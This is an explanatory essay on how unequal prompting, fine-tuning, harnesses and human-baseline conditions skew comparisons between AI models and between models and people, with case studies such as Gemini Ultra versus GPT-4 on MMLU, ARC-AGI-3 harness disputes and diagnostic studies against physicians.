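When software optimizes the prompts, people still make choices that can affect the comparison, but mostly at an earlier stage. Users of the software package *promptolution* (2025) must supply solved questions, a description of the task and a limit on how much text the models may process, and they can add starting prompts. In the chess study, people also wrote the feedback that some optimizers read after a legal but wrong move: "Reassess forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies." An optimizer can pass this chess advice on to the model. However, the same advice was available in every model's search, which nobody can guarantee when different people write the prompts by hand.

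The choice of prompt optimizer can matter more than the choice of model. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five optimizers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks. They deliberately started from bad prompts, one of which told the model to refuse to answer.

| Optimizer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| BootstrapFewShot | 29.7% |
| MIPROv2 | 44.0% |
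| COPRO | 50.9% |
| GEPA | 70.9% |
| ESPO | 74.7% |

ESPO is the team's own method, so its narrow win over GEPA deserves some caution, but the wide gap between those two methods and the rest does not depend on that win. Both use a language model to work out what caused the mistakes. BootstrapFewShot only adds solved examples, and it left the misleading instructions in place.

An optimizer, like a prompt, can also suit one model better than another. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four smaller models. Qwen3 32B had the lowest average of the four with GEPA, about 59%, but the second highest with ESPO, 68.5%. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, where Qwen3 scored 35.4% with GEPA and 91.4% with ESPO, because ESPO had fixed a mismatch in the format of Qwen3's answers. An evaluator who ran GEPA on every model would have ranked Qwen3 last despite treating all the models alike.

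The size of this effect depends on the starting prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, optimizers usually end within one or two points of each other when they start from a prompt a person has already adapted to the task. Some optimizers depend on a good start more than others. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), COPRO did better the more information its starting instruction contained, so careful work on the starting prompt still contributes to the final score. The random seed seems to matter less, at least in that study, where changing it usually moved the results by under two points.

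Researchers also have to choose a search budget for each optimizer. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives every optimizer the same 250 calls and the same starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." Lesort and colleagues used each optimizer's recommended settings instead, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of searching. Budgets with the same number of calls can still differ in how much text the models write. In the chess study, Muse Spark wrote about 8,200 tokens per position and Flash Lite wrote 14, so with the same number of calls, Muse Spark would write nearly 600 times as much text.

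Finally, someone decides how many development questions the optimizer gets. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing among about ten prompts with 30 questions is error-prone. At 75% accuracy, a score on 30 questions has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the top-scoring prompt may have won by chance. Held-out questions keep that luck out of the final score, but they can't recover a better prompt that the optimizer discarded. This may have happened to Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro in the tests by Aali and colleagues. MIPROv2 used 35 questions to choose a prompt, which scored 56.5%, compared with 68.5% for the plain chain-of-thought prompt.

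### Training every model before the test

A more drastic way to equalize preparation is to fine-tune the models, or train them further. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models can seem better than another because its training included more material resembling the test. This problem is broader than contamination, since the material need not contain any test questions. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it.

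In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied this to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 models. They then compared how different benchmarks ranked the models. The training raised the average tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and about 88% after it.

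These values measure agreement between benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the 0.23 for default and optimized prompts. The method could also make the choice of prompt matter less, because a model trained on thousands of examples of a task should no longer need the prompt to explain the task or the form of the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test different prompts on the trained models.

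More agreement also doesn't prove that the new rankings are more correct, because training could have erased real differences along with accidental ones. Zhang and colleagues partly address this. For models without instruction training, they measured how well each one predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning, and the resulting ranking closely matched the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. The shared order therefore seems to reflect something the models already had. Much of it may be size, since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and very unequal models are easier to rank consistently than similar ones.

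Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a test after fine-tuning measures what a model could do once adapted. This is more useful to a company that plans to train a model further than to one that will use it as released.

An evaluator who trains the models instead of choosing a prompt has to choose the training data, which can also become a confound. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on four different sets of about 1,000 reasoning examples. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which training set was used.

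Wang and Heckel's alternative needs almost no data. The model first practices on a single solved question, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. In the second stage, the software rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Using a different solved question changed the result by less than a point. Because training on test questions looks like cheating, they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

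With this method, some apparent advances in reasoning largely disappeared. In published results, versions of a seven-billion-parameter math model given further training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After every version received the same practice, that lead almost vanished, although a version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

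Both methods require changing a model's weights, which developers of commercial models often don't allow. An outside evaluator who compares such models still has to decide whether to use one prompt for all of them or tune one for each.

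## Do developers give rival models the same help as their own?

Many readers first see a benchmark score in a release announcement, where a developer compares its own model with rival models. The developer has tested its own model for months and has a strong incentive to find the prompt and harness that suit it. For the rival models, it usually either copies the scores their developers published or runs the models with an ordinary prompt.

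Unequal prompt tuning can produce a false lead without any cheating. Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's true accuracy varies across prompts along a bell curve with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of two points. The developer tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on the rival. The best of 20 prompts is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if the developer can tell which prompt is best, its model scores about 78.7% on average and the rival 75%. Testing on held-out questions doesn't remove this lead, because the chosen prompt really is better for the developer's model. Removing it requires a similar prompt search for the rival.

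When a developer copies a rival's published score, that score may already reflect plenty of help, because the rival tuned its own model too. But the help may be of a different kind, and the score sometimes comes from a different selection of questions, so the comparison can be skewed in favor of either model.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023, Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google listed Gemini's score of 90.0% beside 86.4% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for the experts on its web page for the model. It acknowledged in a footnote that the evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

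OpenAI had published GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which came from a prompt with five solved examples. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the more elaborate method behind the 90.0%. The model answers each question 32 times, each time with a chain of thought. If enough of the answers agree, the software takes the majority answer. Otherwise it uses the answer that the model gives without a chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

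Google had also run GPT-4 with this method, and the technical report includes all four scores:

| | Five solved examples | 32 chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with the simple prompt, and Gemini leads by about the same margin with the elaborate method. The comparison on the web page used Gemini's better score and GPT-4's worse one, which widened Gemini's lead to 3.6 points. Comparing both models with the elaborate method isn't quite even-handed either, because Google chose that method for giving Gemini Ultra its highest accuracy, and the report describes no search for the method that suited GPT-4 best.

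Microsoft ran such a search the same month. It was OpenAI's largest investor and sold access to GPT-4, so it had as much interest in the result as Google did. Its researchers had already developed Medprompt to prompt GPT-4 on medical exam questions. According to Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, Medprompt selects the most effective worked examples during the test and calls the model several times to refine each answer.

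Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* applied Medprompt to MMLU. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. The team then wrote Medprompt+, which also asks each question with a simpler prompt and uses GPT-4 to guide how the software combines the two sets of answers. This raised the score to 90.10%, just above Gemini's 90.04%.

The difference of 0.06 points is well within sampling error, since MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and each score has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The 3.7-point gain over GPT-4's original score is more informative. It was slightly larger than the lead Google had advertised, and Microsoft said the whole project took "just a couple of days". Some of the gain may have come from the model rather than the prompting, because Microsoft used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, while the 86.4% OpenAI published in March was for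 an earlier one. Medprompt+ relied on confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to ordinary customers, so Google could not have run it.

Microsoft's comparison, in turn, favored GPT-4. Microsoft compared its best result for GPT-4 with Google's published figure for Gemini Ultra, a model that outsiders could not yet test.

The two companies disagreed far more on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In Google's own test, GPT-4 scored 52.9% with four solved examples, just below Gemini Ultra's 53.2%. Microsoft got 68.42% from GPT-4 with no examples. Neither company isolated the cause, which could be the prompt, the scoring rule or the version of the model. Still, the 15-point gap shows that a single run of a rival's model can be unreliable when the evaluator has no reason to investigate a low score.

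Reasoning models soon made Medprompt less valuable. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2%, and OpenAI's o1-preview later scored 96.0%. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that o1-preview outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt even without special prompting, and that few-shot examples lowered its performance.

### "Ideally more than 100 times"

Developers still adjust prompts for newer models, particularly on longer tasks. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software. It disclosed in its methodology notes that it had added two sentences to the prompt. The first was "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times." The second told the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

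The first sentence is a request for effort, which costs money, and the second is a strategy that most programmers already know. Neither contains a clue to any particular bug. Anthropic did not publish a score without the addition, so nobody outside the company knows how much it helped.

Other evaluators got lower scores from the same model. It scored 70.6% on swebench.com, the site of the benchmark's developers, and 65% in Epoch AI's tests. The two added sentences can't account for the whole gap of 7 or 12 points, because much else differed. The developers gave models only a command line in their comparison, while Anthropic also provided a tool for editing files. Anthropic also averaged its score over ten trials and allowed the model a large budget for thinking.

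Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch currently leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, caps the number of tokens, and reminds the model of its remaining budget after every turn. The missing tasks are unlikely to matter much, since leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score on the developers' leaderboard by only 0.1 points. The harness is a more plausible cause. Models' scores improved significantly after Epoch overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Sonnet 4.5's 65% dates from before that upgrade, so it probably understates what the model could do.

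Sonnet 4.5 also came first under the shared set-up on swebench.com, ahead of an earlier Claude Opus (67.6%) and GPT-5 (65%). Anthropic's lead therefore didn't depend on the prompt addition, though the addition may have widened it.

Anthropic also reported a score of 82.0% with what it called "high compute". For this figure, the software generated several solutions in parallel, threw out those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest. Anthropic labeled this result separately, and comparing it with a rival's score from one attempt per task would be misleading.

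The additions on τ²-bench, the successor to the airline help-desk test, are a bigger problem. Anthropic added instructions to the agent's policy in the airline and telecom tasks to address Claude's "known failure modes" under the standard prompt. Developers learn about such failures by watching the model fail at this benchmark or a very similar one, so the added instructions gave Claude guidance based on earlier attempts at much the same test.

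Anthropic also changed the instructions for the simulated telecom customer, which sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. This fixed a fault in the benchmark and would presumably help any model. However, Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own publications and from public leaderboards, and those runs would have lacked the fix unless the rivals had made a similar one.

Conditions varied even between rows of the same table. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the Claude and OpenAI scores came from a harness called Terminus 2, while Google's Gemini scores came from Terminus 1. On the Finance Agent test, an outside company, Vals AI, ran all the models. Readers can see these differences only because Anthropic published its notes.

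### When only one contestant tunes its prompts

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how much a developer gains by being the only one to search for good prompts. The study looked at embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these models to match queries with documents. Many newer embedding models accept a short instruction that describes the task. On MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, the people who submit a model can choose its instructions.

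The researchers tested six models on 11 tasks, with about 40 instructions for each task. Three language models wrote the instructions, which averaged about eight words. The researchers combined the results by Borda count, which gives each model points for its rank on each task and adds them up.

With the default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth of six models. It rose to third when it received its best instruction for each task and its rivals kept their defaults, and to first when its rivals received their worst instructions instead. Each of the other five models also came first when given the same advantage, even bge-small, which ranked last by default. Contributors to a public leaderboard could not arrange this because each sets only its own instructions, but a company that writes its own comparison table controls every prompt in it.

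The rise from fifth to third is the more realistic result, but not all of it reflects an unfair advantage. On several tasks, the default instruction for the BGE models did much worse than most of the alternatives, so part of the gain came from replacing a poor default. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also picked the best instructions by their scores on the test tasks, so some of the gain was luck. All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and bge-large did not pass the top two even with its best instructions.

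Most models' published scores were above the median score across all the instructions tried, as one would expect if contributors already favor wordings that do well. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare choosing prompts this way to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They stress that the bias need not be deliberate, since a developer who reports the prompt that worked best during development will also produce it.

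### A harness that forgets

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, began with OpenAI making the opposite complaint, that its model had received exactly the same treatment as its rivals' models. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps unpublished and uses for official scores, and 13.3% on the public ones. These scores puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics.

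OpenAI traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction, which summarizes old history, raised Sol's score on the public games to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

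The two settings let Sol remember only what it had seen or worked out for itself, so neither gave it a hint about the games. OpenAI also uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, for tasks unrelated to puzzles.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness called Schema, which had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games. The team also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Sol therefore had more help than it did with OpenAI's harness, which let it keep its own thoughts but didn't give it a method of investigation or a second attempt.

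OpenAI argues mainly that its models retain their reasoning in everyday use as well as in training, so a test without retained reasoning measures a condition few customers will encounter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets the goal of using the same procedure for every test taker, so that nobody benefits from additional "information, context, strategy, or answers".

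Using the same harness for every model can still favor some of them. Discarding private reasoning does little harm to a model that writes its plans in its visible notes, but a lot to one that doesn't. The Decoder also describes a dispute over equal treatment, specifically whether ARC Prize had connected to the models through an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already present in Claude's own interface.

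ARC Prize has a good counterargument. If every provider brings its own memory system, the score also measures the quality of that system. Outsiders also can't fully inspect the system, because the retained reasoning is hidden from the evaluator.

OpenAI had much to gain from the new figure. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Opus 5 had set a new high score of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's 38.3% was higher, but OpenAI had run the test itself, on different games and with a different harness, and ARC Prize had only had time to test Opus 5 at one reasoning setting. In the same post, OpenAI advised developers to switch to its newer programming interface and evaluators to rely on tests that use its preferred settings.

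OpenAI's comparison did not test rival models in their own developers' software. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) cite a score of 42.83% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This comparison isn't fair either, because Claude Code can run programs and OpenAI's harness could not. Still, the score suggests that OpenAI might not have led if its rivals had received help from their own developers.

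### Two scores for one model

In September ARC Prize ran its own test of the effect of memory. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games under two conditions, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

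| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's complaint was largely justified, because an independent evaluator found an even larger effect on games that OpenAI could not have used for tuning. The usual summary, 62.7% against 99.9%, compares the best result under each condition. When both conditions use the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort.

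Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. This is likely because a model without its earlier thoughts has to redo them at every move, so it benefits from thinking longer each time. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. The best standard run cost $26,098, and the best adapter run cost $18,817.

The bottom row is harder to explain. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter has no reasoning to retain, yet adding it raised the score by more than 61 points. Perhaps most of that gain came from how the adapter handles the game's history. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published separate results for the two features, so how much each contributed is unknown.

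Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports, including one by her own outlet, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's older 7.8% on the standard harness. The 92-point difference combines a change of model with a change of harness. On the standard harness, Astra beat Sol by about 55 points, so even the fair comparison shows a very large improvement. Switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37 points. Calculating the two effects in the opposite order, with the harness changed first, as with the old and new prompts in the replay experiments, would require Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize's list of results does not include.

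ARC Prize now reports both conditions because, it says, they answer different questions. The standard harness compares models through one minimal interface. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its provider built for it.

Keeping good notes is a real ability, and the standard harness rewards it. Astra invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game, the controls and its next moves. A model can therefore score low on the standard harness because it keeps poor notes, even if it understands the games well when it remembers its own reasoning.

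By November the choice of condition decided which model came first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores for two of the leading models and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists an ARC-AGI-3 score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2. It lists one score per model but not the harness used. Fable 5.2 presumably used the adapter, since 97.7% is far above its 81.2% on the standard harness.

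The standard ranking is more informative because its scores are spread over more than 30 points. With the adapter, memory features brought all three models within three points of the maximum. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the order of scores this close could easily be chance.

ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for every result. But the ARC-AGI-3 column in its summary list has 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without a label showing that the harness changed between the two results. Constantin objected to this comparison.

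### Harnesses that models build for themselves

One way to address unequal engineering help is to make each model do its own engineering. Lehmann and Vahdati tried this on ARC-AGI-3. Each model started with the same small set of files and the same general-purpose coding tool, and wrote its own harness for the games. The harness then played five development games. The model received the record of those games, including scores and costs, and could revise its code. After two rounds of this, the researchers tested all three versions on 20 other public games.

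Nobody edited the code or gave advice between the stages. People still wrote the starting files, the instructions, the documentation and the coding tool, and they decided what feedback each model would get. But every model received the same help, so none could benefit from a more skilled or more patient team.

The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each. The harnesses ranged from scoring zero to playing almost perfectly. Their first versions averaged 24.5 points out of 100 on the 20 held-out games.

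The revisions helped much less than the models' own evidence suggested. Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out ones (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. In one attempt, Sol changed how its harness handled memory, observations and the number of moves, and its score rose from 29 to 54. In another, it wrote a cheaper harness with less memory, and its score fell from 44 to 22.

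Every model changed its code at every opportunity, although the rules allowed it to keep the old version. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead selected the version that had done best on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.5 points. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

Human engineers did far better with some of the same models. The harnesses Claude Opus 5 built at one high reasoning setting averaged 39.95 after two revisions. With Tycho, a harness Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague, the same model at the same setting scored 100 on every public game. The gap is only a rough measure of the value of human help, because Tycho's developers used the full public set when choosing how it should play. Tycho also keeps the complete record of each game available to the model, while the harnesses Opus built mostly relied on code written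 in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game.

The advantage of human engineering may shrink as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it built itself, close to the 99.9% it reached with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games.

Self-built harnesses also change what the test measures, because a low score can result from poor engineering, poor play or both. To separate the two, the researchers had some models play with harnesses that other models had built. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did no better with Sol's harnesses, so their own play was limiting their scores. Sol scored close to zero with Claude Sonnet's harnesses, so Sonnet's low scores were at least partly due to its engineering.

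## What is comparable help for human participants?

Many benchmarks have a human baseline, the performance of people on the same test, and a developer whose model beats it can claim to have passed human level. But people also get help. Someone explains the task to them, decides how long they have and what they may look up, and usually pays them. The comparison can be unfair to the model or to the people, depending on which got more useful help.

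### Worked examples for GPT-4 only

*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 and three older OpenAI models could keep track of what the people in a story know and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In one of the 16 stories, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah will assume that her shoes are under her dress. The correct answer is yes, because she doesn't know that anyone moved them.

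GPT-4 scored about 79% with only the story and the question. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score by ten points, and also adding two worked examples raised it to 100%. In one example, Ian replaces Anne's lasagna with spaghetti while she is out, and the prompt includes the explanation that Anne can't know this because she wasn't there. The 125 people who took the test online scored 87%.

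The human participants saw no worked examples. Each story disappeared after 18 seconds, so they had to answer from memory, while GPT-4 had the story in its prompt throughout. Participants could only click yes or no. The researchers marked the models' written replies by hand and accepted some that listed several possibilities if the correct reasoning was among them, although this mostly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo.

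Moghaddam and Honey acknowledge in a supplement that a direct comparison is "not warranted" because the conditions differed so much. But they report the human score of 87% alongside GPT-4's scores in the abstract, and in the discussion they describe GPT-4 as exceeding human performance on the test. A reader who skips the supplement would probably conclude that GPT-4 understood the stories better than people did.

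The study is better evidence about the prompts. GPT-4's whole 21-point gain came from four of the 16 stories, on which it averaged only 16% without help. Worked examples unrelated to beliefs, about photographs or everyday mishaps, also raised its score on those four stories. The examples therefore seem to have helped more by getting GPT-4 to reason in writing than by teaching it how beliefs work, although four stories are a small sample. In later results, few-shot examples generally helped on such tests, but a plain request for step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

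### Instructions for people only

The opposite mistake led researchers to underrate models on grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Lakretz and colleagues tested GPT-2 and other transformers on such nested sentences in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). The models were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet", but with them they got the inner verb, "holds", wrong more often than random guessing would. People also made more errors on the longer sentences but stayed above chance. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the team concluded that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling such nesting.

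Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison was unequal. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the people in such experiments had received instructions, while the models had received no prompt. Lampinen gave two versions of another model, Chinchilla, a prompt with either two or eight example sentences. The two-example prompt contained fewer examples and less information than the people's instructions, but with it the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every kind of nested sentence. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

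Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the prompt may not explain the whole reversal. The improvement from two examples to eight is cleaner evidence of the prompt's effect, because the models stayed the same. But the original conclusion was about transformers in general, so one transformer that matches people after less instruction than they had is enough to refute it.

Researchers can keep the help comparable by changing the instructions for people and models together. Lappin describes a 2026 study in which Ilinykh and colleagues asked five models to write stories for sequences of film images, using the instructions that people had received for the same task. When the team gave the models a longer prompt, it also recruited new people to write from that prompt. On the study's coherence measure, people led the best model by 0.50 to 0.45 with the short prompt and by 0.48 to 0.46 with the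 long one. Reusing the old human score would have doubled the second lead from 0.02 to 0.04.

### Doctors without a library

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic harness from Microsoft in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One simulated doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

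The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. One language model uses the case file to answer the questions, and another grades the diagnosis. The table shows the results and the estimated cost of visits and tests per case.

| Test taker | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
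|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (average) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The abstract describes MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as the physicians. Very little of that lead came from the harness, because o3 scored almost as well with a plain prompt. The harness mainly made o3's diagnoses cheaper, although it raised the accuracy of weaker models more than o3's.

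The conditions for the physicians are a bigger concern than the prompt. All 21 were generalists, who in practice might refer such cases to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines, chatbots or other outside resources. This was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But doctors can normally consult colleagues, textbooks and guidelines, and Nori and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

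The models had no search engine either, but the lack of one probably hurt the doctors more. A model trained on an enormous amount of text can recall facts about rare diseases that a family doctor would expect to look up.

Two smaller differences may also have favored the AI. The physicians were asked to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, so some may have traded accuracy for speed. MAI-DxO's developers could refine their system on 248 older cases, while the physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right.

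The choice of cases probably doesn't explain the gap. The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the main AI scores cover all 304. But the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

The study is good evidence that o3 far outperforms a generalist who works alone from memory on these cases. Even the best physician, at 41%, scored below GPT-4o. The study can't show how much of the gap would remain if the doctors had reference works or were specialists. It also provides little evidence about ordinary practice, because every case involved a serious disease and the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy patient.

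### Identical conditions or a fair chance?

Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, recommends treating people and models identically by default. If people need instructions, the model should get them too, and if people do well without examples, a model's performance shouldn't be called human-level unless it also does well without them. Researchers who treat the two differently should say so and justify it. By this standard, GPT-4's 79% on the theory-of-mind stories is the score to compare with people's 87%.

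In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that identical conditions can hide what a test taker is able to do. He distinguishes competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they manage to show). For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity that their poor motor control conceals.

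Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it takes such obstacles into account. One way to do this is to give people a machine's limitations. Some image classifiers confidently label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People given the same kind of choice agreed with the machines more often than expected by chance. Researchers can also give machines human limitations, or use different materials for people and machines.

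In the example of Sarah's shoes, suppose an evaluator tries to make the conditions identical by giving both sides the story, no examples, and a yes-or-no choice. People could still think silently before clicking, while GPT-4 could reason only in its visible reply. The 18-second limit would be even harder to match. If the evaluator deleted the story from the prompt before asking the question, the model would have to guess, while people would still remember most of what they had read.

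A species-fair test would let the model write out its reasoning and let people keep the story on the screen. A failure would then be better evidence that the model or person couldn't follow what Sarah knows. However, the evaluator has to decide which obstacles to remove, and anyone determined to excuse a failure can always propose more help. The help also must not supply the ability being tested. "Let's think step by step" clearly doesn't, but the example about Anne's lasagna might, because it explains almost the same inference that Sarah's story requires.

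Firestone was mainly concerned with how to interpret machines' failures, where his argument is most convincing. If a model succeeds once an obstacle is gone, it had the ability. But its success doesn't show that it is better than people, who might also improve with similar help. The 125 participants didn't get the lasagna example or unlimited reading time. With that help, they might also have scored close to 100%.

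### Matching each kind of help

An evaluator who wants to match the help has to consider at least nine kinds.

| Help | For people | For a model | Exact counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An explanation of the task | The same words in the prompt | Nearly, if the model can follow instructions |
| Examples | Solved questions before the test | Few-shot examples | Yes, in content |
| Practice | Trial questions | Earlier attempts left in the prompt | Only if the harness keeps them |
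| Feedback | "Right" or "wrong" after an answer | The same message | Yes, during the test |
| Tools | Paper, books, search, colleagues | Notes, search, code, other models | For some tools |
| Time | Minutes | Tokens, moves or money | No |
| Pay | Wages and bonuses | None | No |
| Selection | Who takes part and whose results count | Which model, version and settings | No |
| Attempts | Tries at each question | Runs of each question | Only if both sides remember, or neither does |

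*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, few-shot examples, response format and access to tools. These are the easiest kinds of help to match, because an evaluator can give most of them to both groups unchanged. But the same wording can be clearer to one group than to the other, and prompt authors usually test their wording on the model many times before the final run.

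The nearest human equivalent of that work is a pilot study, in which researchers first try out a test on a few people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends pilots to check that participants understand the task and don't find it more tiring than expected. If a prompt author revises the model's instructions 20 times and nobody pilots the human participants' instructions, the model has had more help, even if the model and the participants read the same final text.

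Practice and feedback are harder to match. People get used to a test and also get tired, while a model that starts each question in a new conversation does neither. Cowley and colleagues suggest giving each person the questions in a different order, so that practice and fatigue don't always affect the same questions. The prompt's author can also learn from feedback on the development questions and pass the lessons on to the model. Participants don't get this help unless the researchers use what they learn from the pilot.

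Some tools have a close equivalent, such as a calculator for a person and a calculator program for a model, but a colleague does not. A second copy of the same model can check an answer, but it has the same training and is likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, whereas a doctor might consult a colleague because that person knows something different.

Giving a person and a model the same number of minutes would be meaningless, because a model can write thousands of words in the time a person takes to read a page. An evaluator can instead set no time limit and report how much time each used, or give both the same monetary budget. A monetary budget depends on wages and computing prices, which have nothing to do with ability.

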